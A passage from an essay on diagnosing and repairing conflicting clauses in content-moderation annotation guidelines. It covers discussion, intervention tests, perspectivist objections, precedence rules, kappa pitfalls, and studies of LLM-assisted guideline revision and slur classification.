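One of the paper's examples looks very much like a clause conflict. Annotators sorting payments into categories split over a bill from a business called Leisure Tea House. Three chose "Food & Dining", which covers beverages, and two chose "Culture & Leisure", which covers spending at leisure venues such as cinemas, bars, and chess and card rooms. Both rules apply, they require different labels, and the wording the paper quotes doesn't rank them. The two in the minority had a good argument, since bars also sell drinks and the guideline lists them as leisure venues. The paper attributes the split to the "inherent ambiguity" of businesses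 that span two categories, but everyone could see what a tea house is. If the same annotators split the same way over other tea houses, adding a sentence to the guideline would probably end the dispute.

The project did look for faults before the main round. In a pilot, all ten annotators labelled about 50 items from each dataset, and the team answered their questions and revised the guideline. This should have caught the common conflicts, but it would often miss a rare one. If 1 per cent of items fall under a pair of conflicting clauses, a pilot of 50 items has a 60 per cent chance of including none of them.

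### What discussion can settle

If people disagree because one of them missed something, discussion should help. Schaekermann and colleagues had crowd workers classify texts alone and then put them into groups of three, each with exactly one dissenter. The groups discussed each disputed text in writing over two rounds. Afterwards every worker privately chose one of the two labels or "irresolvable", so nobody had to feign agreement. One task was to detect sarcasm, and the other was to decide whether a text expresses a certain relation. The researchers knew the right answers only for the relation task. Discussion could improve accuracy. Whether a group settled a case depended on the reasons for the disagreement, how divided people were at the start, and how much and how well they argued.

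*Cicero* (2019) reports a larger gain from live discussion. On a relation task, average accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for earlier systems that showed workers each other's general justifications without real discussion.

These gains in accuracy depend on there being a right answer. When the guideline supports two answers, annotators can reach agreement through discussion without finding anything out. Suppose the team picks groups of three from its ten annotators to discuss the quoted slurs, and each group has one dissenter. Of the 96 possible groups, 60 have two members who favour A and 36 have two who favour B. If the dissenter always gives in, every group will report that it has resolved the matter, but 62.5 per cent of the possible groups will label the comments toxic and the rest will label them not toxic.

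Several separate groups are therefore more informative than one. If they all reach the same label and point to the same sentence in the guideline, the answer was probably there and some annotators had missed it. If they reach opposite labels with equal confidence, the guideline doesn't contain the answer, and each group has replaced its members' individual views of which clause takes priority with a shared one.

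### A test by intervention

Several causes can produce the same pattern of disagreement, so the most direct way to tell them apart is to change one thing at a time and see how the disagreement changes. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) takes a similar approach to group judgements in general, matching the remedy to the kind of uncertainty. It notes that collecting full context for every case is often impractical, which is a good reason to work on a sample.

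For the quoted slurs, the team might choose 30 of the disputed A/B comments and 30 clear ones, and give them to the same ten annotators in four steps:

1. Repeat the comments unchanged after about two weeks.
2. Show clauses A and B beside each comment, and ask whether each condition holds before asking for the label.
3. Add context, such as the comment's thread and the article it responds to.
4. State a precedence rule. Tell a random half of the annotators that A prevails and the other half that B prevails.

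This sequence combines remedies that researchers have mostly studied separately, so it would be worth testing as a whole on a known clause conflict. The clear comments act as a control. If annotators also disagree less on those, they may simply be taking more care because they know someone is checking.

Annotators who change many of their labels in the first step don't have a fixed personal rule for which clause takes priority. They may be making accidental errors, guessing or undecided. If annotators repeat their labels and the disagreement between them stays the same, accidental errors can't explain much of it.

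The second step catches forgotten clauses. An annotator who has been labelling every quoted slur toxic may see clause B, realise that it applies, and change the label. If the annotators disagree about whether B's condition holds, the wording of B or the comment is unclear. If nearly all agree that both conditions hold but they still choose different labels, the team has found a clause conflict, and the remaining steps are there to confirm it.

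Context helps when people can't tell what a comment means. If a comment is only a slur in quotation marks followed by a question mark, the writer may be objecting to someone else's language or enjoying the chance to repeat it. The previous comment in the thread will usually show which. Context doesn't help with the complaint about the bus shelter, because its meaning was already clear.

The fourth step uses two opposite rulings because agreement after only one can mislead. If clause A prevails, every comment that contains a slur is toxic, and annotators no longer have to decide whether the writer was reporting or condemning abuse. Their disagreement disappears even if its cause was vague wording in clause B. If B prevails, they still have to make that decision, so any disagreement about B's meaning will remain. Disagreement caused only by the clause conflict should disappear under both rulings.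 Before the step, about 60 per cent of the labels in each half should be "toxic", allowing for chance variation. Afterwards, apart from slips, the figure should be 100 per cent in the half told that A prevails and zero in the other.

Ten annotators is a small sample, and adding comments to the test doesn't make up for that, because each person's labels for quoted slurs are correlated. The result is still clear if one of the ten ignores the ruling, but if four do, the team should repeat the test with new annotators before drawing any conclusion.

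### When the split survives a clear ruling

Some annotators may still disagree after the team has told them which clause prevails. They may misunderstand the ruling, refuse to follow it, or disagree with it so deeply that they keep finding reasons why it doesn't apply.

To separate these, it helps to also ask annotators which label the rule requires for the comment and whether they think that label is right. An annotator who gets the first question wrong has misunderstood. One who answers it correctly but chooses the opposite label is refusing to follow the rule, perhaps without quite admitting it, as may have happened with the people who left piracy unflagged under Cisco's guideline. One who follows the rule but objects to it is labelling correctly under the prescriptive approach, and the team has a record of her objection.

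Disagreements about values can be hard to recognise because they reappear as disputes about what words mean. An annotator who believes that printing a slur always does harm may accept the ruling that clause B prevails, then argue that a person who spells the word out in full is repeating abuse rather than "reporting" it. The ruling has settled which clause takes priority, but her belief still affects her labels through how she interprets the vague term "reporting".

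Values may still have contributed to a split that closes. Xu and Jurgens stress that sources of disagreement interact, and they cite work in which moral values influenced judgements of offensiveness more strongly than geographic or cultural background did. Such values probably also affect how some people rank clauses. An annotator who has been the target of a slur may put the ban first, while one who has had a complaint deleted for quoting abuse may put the exemption first. "Clause conflict" and "differing values" would then both be correct explanations, because the guideline didn't rank the clauses and the annotators ranked them according to their own values. The evidence that values affect this ranking is indirect, since the research, as Xu and Jurgens describe it, relates people's traits to their labels rather than to the clauses they favour. They also warn that group membership doesn't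 reliably predict what an individual will do.

### Whether the split should be removed at all

Perspectivist researchers would object to the aim of this exercise because they hold that a single correct label often doesn't exist and that reducing annotators' answers to one can erase minority views. *Perspectivist Approaches to Natural Language Processing* surveys datasets that preserve each annotator's labels, along with methods for analysing and modelling the differences.

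The objection is strong in the running example. Suppose the six annotators who favour A belong to the group the slur insults and the four who favour B do not. If the team announces that B takes priority and relabels everything, all ten will agree, and the data will no longer show that the people most affected wanted the word removed. The team was right to call the original split a fault in the guideline, but this was also a convenient way to avoid asking who favoured A and who favoured B. For a study of how people experience abuse, the team should keep the split in the data and might do better not to rule between A and B at all.

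A moderation system, by contrast, has to leave the complaint up or take it down. Three of the ten people whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed believed that some of their items were truly ambiguous but needed a single label for the next stage of their work. More elaborate models don't remove this need. Xu and Jurgens describe a method called jury learning, which predicts how individual annotators would vote. The operator still has to choose the make-up of the jury, and a jury with six members who favour A will remove the comment as surely as a rule that A prevails. But the woman whose complaint was removed could at least read the rule and argue with it. A service that only hides comments according to each reader's own settings has less need of a common answer and could keep more of the annotators' differing judgements.

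Perspectivists also need to know why annotators disagreed, since a label that resulted from fatigue or a forgotten clause doesn't reflect a perspective. Xu and Jurgens acknowledge that data in this field may mix meaningful differences of view with confusion and tiredness. They add that preserving perspectives requires richer annotation and more computing, and that someone must decide whose perspectives to preserve.

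A team can meet much of the objection by keeping the labels from both before and after the ruling. The earlier labels show how annotators ranked the clauses when nobody had told them how. Whoever decides which clause prevails should see these labels, preferably with the annotators' own opinions of the comments, which the team should ask for separately. The team should train the classifier on the later labels.

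## Repairing a guideline and checking the repair

Once a team knows that two clauses conflict, it can repair the guideline in several ways, which differ in how much work they take and how much else they change.

### Matching the repair to the conflict

The easiest repair is a precedence rule. For the quoted slurs, the team could add a sentence saying that B takes precedence over A, much as Cisco did for quoted threats in its harassment guideline. This changes the labels only of comments in the conflict set, and a program can recompute those labels if annotators recorded which clause they applied. But the label of every quoted slur would then depend on B's wording.

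A precedence rule also covers only the pair it names. Four pairs of clauses in the small guideline can conflict, and ruling that B prevails over A and D over C leaves two unresolved. "My boss called me an idiot in front of customers" still falls under both B and C, and a comment that criticises the transport minister with a slur still falls under both A and D. The shorter rule "exemptions prevail over bans" would settle all four pairs, but it would also allow slurs against officials. Ranking the clauses in the order B, A, D, C settles all four without allowing those slurs. In a guideline with forty clauses, though, a full ranking means ruling on hundreds of pairs that nobody has seen together in a comment.

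Precedence can also exempt too much, because it decides the label of the whole comment. Suppose the woman who reported the slur on the bus shelter had added that her neighbour was an idiot for defending it. If B outranks C, her own insult is exempt as well as the quotation. Narrower conditions avoid this. Clause A could cover slurs "unless the writer quotes them to report or condemn them", and C could get the same exception for quoted insults. The team can then delete B, and the remark about the neighbour is toxic under C. This takes more drafting and fresh judgements from annotators. In *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) used a narrower condition to separate two labels for the speaker of a short text, excluding from "parent" anyone the text shows to be elderly or a grandparent.

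If two overlapping categories matter equally, as with "abusive" and "hateful", it is simpler to let annotators choose both. Separate labels take longer to collect, and they don't settle a conflict between A and B. Somebody still has to turn "contains a slur" and "quotes abuse to report it" into a decision about the comment, although that person can at least be identified. Oortwijn, Ossenkoppele and Betti (2021), in *Interrater Disagreement Resolution*, recommend offering "ambiguous" as an answer so that annotators don't have to choose arbitrarily. They would also require annotators to state the source of the ambiguity, because the answer could otherwise hide a fault in the guideline.

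Some conflicts are too specific for a general rule. For these, the team can decide how to label one real comment, then add the comment, its label and the reason to the guideline as an example. This is quick, but annotators have to work out which other comments the example applies to.

Referral to a specialist suits rare cases in which a mistake would be serious. It takes time, and it fails if annotators don't recognise such a case, as with the two Himba posts that nobody at Meta escalated. The guideline also stays broken unless somebody adds the specialist's decisions to it.

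### Asking annotators to find the hard cases

A team can search for awkward cases instead of waiting for them to turn up. For *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021), Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease asked workers on Mechanical Turk to search the internet for pictures that would be hard to label under the question "Is there a dog in this image?" Each worker submitted one picture with a short tag describing the problem. The requester, who commissioned the labels, then marked selected pictures "yes" or "no", and these rulings went into the instructions for the workers who did the labelling.

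The searchers found problems that the researchers had missed. One submitted a photograph of a chihuahua tagged "toy dog", a term for small breeds as well as for children's toys. Another sent a photograph of a man, which the researchers took for spam until they recognised him as the television personality Dog the Bounty Hunter.

When workers could see what earlier workers had found, 93 per cent of their example pictures fitted the task, compared with 60 per cent when they worked alone. The share that the researchers judged useful rose only from 27 to 33 per cent, a difference of one picture, since each group had 15.

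Pradhan and colleagues report that labelling was more accurate with ambiguous examples than with random ones. Surprisingly, tags alone worked better than pictures alone or the two together, perhaps because a single picture can represent a concept badly. Workers also applied the rulings to similar cases. After learning that robot dogs didn't count, they labelled stuffed toys correctly too. They improved less on wolves and foxes, which some people can't tell from dogs whatever the instructions are. The experiment was small, with nine workers for each version of the instructions, and the researchers played the requester.

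A moderation team could adapt the method by asking annotators to find or write comments that get different labels under two clauses. This would target conflicts more directly than asking for any ambiguous comment.

### The thousand comments after a ruling

Suppose the team with the thousand comments rules that B prevails over A and D over C. Nine of the ten annotators follow both rulings, and one still labels all 100 conflict comments toxic. On each of these comments, 9 of the 45 pairs of annotators (20 per cent) now disagree. The slips on the 900 clear comments do not change.

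| Guideline | Disagreement on conflict comments | Disagreement on all comments | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ruling | 0.507 | 0.086 | 0.78 |
| B over A, D over C | 0.200 | 0.055 | 0.84 |
| A over B, C over D | 0.200 | 0.055 | 0.87 |

Disagreement on the conflict comments falls by three-fifths, but κ rises by only 0.06. Even if no disagreement remained on those comments, mistakes on the clear comments would keep κ at 0.89. A team that judged the repair by κ alone might think it was hardly worth making.

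The last row shows the opposite ruling, again with one dissenter. It reduces disagreement by the same amount and gives a slightly higher κ. The κ is 0.03 higher only because 30 per cent of all labels are "toxic" under this ruling, instead of 22 per cent. Annotators would therefore agree less often by chance, so the same observed agreement produces a higher κ. A team that chose the ruling with the higher κ would remove every quoted slur because of this difference in chance agreement.

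### Who should decide, and what to record

The person responsible for the policy should choose between A and B, because the choice depends on what the service wants its rules to achieve. A vote among annotators is a poor substitute because the result depends on who is on the team, and the majority can be wrong about what a requester wants. In one of the dog tasks, the requester wanted wolves and foxes to count as dogs because the labels were for a model that had to avoid animals. In another, only animals that people confuse with dogs counted as "fake dogs". For these two tasks, the majority of nine workers was wrong on more than half of the ambiguous pictures, even when the instructions included randomly chosen examples.

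Oortwijn and colleagues warn against a "dictator" who forces an answer on disputed items, and they count majority vote as one way of doing so. They argue that persistent disagreement usually means the task or guideline is unclear, and that a forced answer hides the problem. Their objection applies less to someone who rules on the guideline's clauses and publishes the reason, since that repairs the guideline.

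Small conventions can accidentally decide which of two conflicting clauses takes precedence. When a case stayed ambiguous after review, *WhoSaidIt* kept the annotator's original label unless there was clear evidence against it. This is reasonable for a team short of time, but when clauses conflict, it makes one annotator's own ranking of them the official answer.

A useful record lists the two clauses, the ruling, the person who made it and the date. It should also give the reason, the best opposing argument, and two example comments, one just inside the ruling and one just outside. For the quoted slurs, the reason might be that residents must be able to tell each other about abuse in their neighbourhood, even though some readers will see a word they find unwelcome. An annotator who knows this reason can work out what to do with a slur quoted from a court hearing. If the service later opens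 a section for children, the policy's owner can see that the reason may no longer hold there.

### Checking the repair

Annotators who discussed a conflict may remember the answers, so the team should test the repair on new A/B comments and give at least some of them to annotators who took no part in the discussion. It should compare the labels with the ruling as well as with each other. The sample should also include similar comments that the exemption doesn't cover, such as slurs aimed directly at someone, because annotators who have just learned the exemption may apply it too widely.

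To check for unintended effects, the team samples old comments whose labels the revision should not affect and has annotators label them again under the new text. If more labels change than slips would explain, the revision applies more widely than intended or conflicts with another clause. A small sample can easily miss a rare fault. If a new rule wrongly changes the label of one comment in a hundred, the team needs a sample of about 300 for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such comment.

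If the ruling passes both checks, the team has to relabel all the affected data, including the test set and the comments on which annotators agreed. With three annotators per comment, about 10 of the 60 quoted slurs would have been unanimously labelled toxic. All 10 labels are wrong under the new ruling, and the team would miss them if it relabelled only the disputed comments.

Oortwijn and colleagues met this problem in a project that labelled journal articles on the history of philosophy. The annotators discovered that they disagreed about what counted as a "wide-scope" historical claim. Agreement (κ) was about 0.45 on the two questions that used the term, compared with 0.71 for the whole task. They settled each disagreement by discussion, but nobody could be sure that the labels they had agreed on from the start would stay the same under the clearer definition. Unclear instructions accounted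 for 21 per cent of the disagreements, and inconsistent labelling for 62 per cent.

In another project, annotators judged which paragraphs by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine gave evidence of his views on knowledge. Some paragraphs only described other people's views, which raises much the same problem as a quoted slur. The team added a rule that such paragraphs were not evidence. After this and other repairs, κ rose from about 0.65 to 1. The annotators had settled every case between them, so the final κ is not evidence that a new group would reach the same answers from the written guideline.

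### Revising for the largest group of errors

Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026), in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, automated much of this work for a different task, marking diseases and other biomedical terms in research abstracts. They started from guidelines written for people and repeated these steps:

1. A model labels ten abstracts, and a program compares its labels with existing expert labels.
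2. The program groups the discrepancies by the two labels involved and selects the largest group.
3. A model compares those errors with cases it got right and explains the difference.
4. It turns the explanation into one rule of the form "if, then, except".
5. It adds the rule to the guideline, with instructions not to change the outcome of cases that were already correct.
6. The model labels the ten abstracts again. If the score doesn't improve, the process stops and discards the last revision.

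In one run, GPT-5 missed seven general disease terms, often where an abstract listed a patient's conditions. With the new rule, which was to mark each condition in such a list, it made only one such error. Five errors of another type also disappeared. But the revision created false positives, including one in a sentence about a disorder "characterized by copper accumulation", where the model presumably marked the accumulation itself.

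The revisions typically raised F₁ by 0.01 to 0.03 on 100 other abstracts from each of three collections. For GPT-5 on the disease collection, F₁ rose from 0.73 to 0.76. Giving the model the original guideline had raised it far more, from 0.46 to 0.73. The gains from revision were statistically significant for Gemini on all three collections but not for DeepSeek on any. Two rounds of revision with GPT-5 on one collection cost an estimated four dollars and took 28 minutes. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that ten abstracts may be too few and that there is no standard way to check a guideline's quality.

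The loop needs a trustworthy set of correct labels, which a team doesn't have when two clauses conflict. Suppose a team ran it on the thousand comments, with the majority vote as the correct answer and a model that usually applies B over A. The largest group of errors would be the sixty quoted slurs, and the loop would probably write a rule that A prevails. The guideline would then include six annotators' own ranking of the clauses, without anyone having decided that they were right.

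### Relabelling where it matters most

Relabelling everything is often too expensive. Gao and colleagues at the language-learning company Duolingo had about 195,000 short texts labelled by the sort of character who might say them, such as a child, a parent or a vegetarian. Annotators had worked from one-line definitions and interpreted them differently. The team had GPT-4o summarise patterns in samples of the old labels, and language experts turned the summaries into a longer guideline.

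Claude 3.7 Sonnet then labelled texts under the new guideline. The team selected texts for relabelling, taking about two where the model disagreed with the old label for every one where it agreed. One trained annotator per language relabelled them without seeing the model's answers. Annotators flagged unclear cases, which the team discussed and wrote into later versions of the guideline.

Agreement between old and new labels ranged from a κ of 0.12 for "child" to 0.80 for "elderly". For "male" it was 0.91 in Japanese but 0.03 in English. Much of the difficulty with gender came from sentences such as "My wife is smart", from which some annotators had inferred that the speaker was a man. The new guideline disallowed this inference. These values exaggerate how much the labels changed across the whole collection, since the sample favoured disputed texts. They also don't show whether the labels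 improved. Because each language had only one annotator, the team couldn't measure whether people agreed more under the new guideline.

*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built at the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu, that avoids retraining. It keeps a library of labelled posts as precedents. For each new post, it retrieves the 16 most similar precedents and takes a vote among the current labels of those that are similar enough. If none is, the post goes to a human reviewer. To change the policy, moderators find affected precedents by keyword and similarity, review them, update the labels and recorded reasons, and keep a versioned list of the changes.

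The test used 50,000 posts about antagonism between men and women, sorted into four levels of risk. Adding four exemptions, including one for factual accounts of a single individual, changed the labels of 10,000 posts.

| System | Precision and recall, old policy | Precision and recall, new policy |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelled precedents | 84.6%, 83.9% | 82.9%, 82.8% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 77.2%, 76.6% | 65.1%, 65.6% |

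Precision is the share of posts given a label that deserve it, and recall is the share of posts deserving a label that receive it, both averaged over the four levels. The precedent system performed well after the policy change, but the comparison with the fine-tuned model overstates its advantage. A classifier that was right on 77 per cent of posts and kept applying the old policy after a fifth of the labels changed would be right on only about 62 per cent, plus a few it got right by chance. The fine-tuned model's result is close to that, so retraining it on the new labels might have recovered most of the loss.

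A library of precedents also takes a lot of work to maintain. Reducing the library from 40,000 cases to 1,000 lowered F₁ from 83.8 to 64.0. Any quoted slur that moderators failed to relabel would still count as a vote for the old policy. The library stores a reason for each ruling, but only the labels are counted as votes.

### How repairs go wrong

Every added rule makes a guideline longer and can conflict with the existing rules. Duolingo's label for meat-eaters began as a one-line definition and grew into a list with a special case for going fishing. Under the final version, "I don't eat raw fish" suggests a meat-eater, because the speaker may eat cooked fish, while "I don't eat eggs" appears as an example of rejecting all animal products. An annotator who meets "I don't eat pork" could follow either example. The version for models resolves this with an instruction to choose "meat-eater"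 if unsure. Gao and colleagues found that the long rules greatly improved models' results for meat-eaters, but three models did slightly better on the label "serious" without them.

Training can also produce agreement without improving the rule. For the Xiaohongshu posts, reviewers rechecked a random tenth of the labels in each of five rounds, and moderators had to redo a batch unless agreement exceeded 95 per cent. Repeating this would eventually teach people to apply almost any rule consistently, even a bad one. The threshold can also miss a conflict. If annotators slipped as often as in the running example, a guideline whose clauses split them six to four on 2 per cent of comments would barely pass.

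Models can adopt the words of a new rule without applying it any better. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight models on 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed. At least five annotators from the relevant community had judged each post. For the models whose prompts could be changed, the researchers compared a bare task description with one that defined reclaimed and derogatory use.

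The definitions brought labels closer to the community's judgement for some models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 2, but made the labels from Llama 3 and WildChat worse. The effect on explanations was more uniform across models, which repeated the wording of the definitions whichever label they chose. "Reclamatory", a word from the longer prompt, became the most distinctive term in explanations of why a use of the n-word was derogatory. Most of these models are small or older, so newer ones may follow definitions better.

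Adding an exemption like B can also make a model more tolerant of slurs the exemption was never meant to excuse, as Chance and Chang found with ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google. They added a sentence to its hate-speech policy stating that reclaimed language was not a violation. The model's average estimate of the probability that a post broke the policy fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. F₁ for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but a program that called every post reclaimed would have scored about 0.74, because about 59 per cent of the posts were reclaimed uses. Chance and Chang conclude that the model became more lenient without getting better at telling the two uses apart. That may be slightly too harsh, since the estimates fell further for reclaimed uses.
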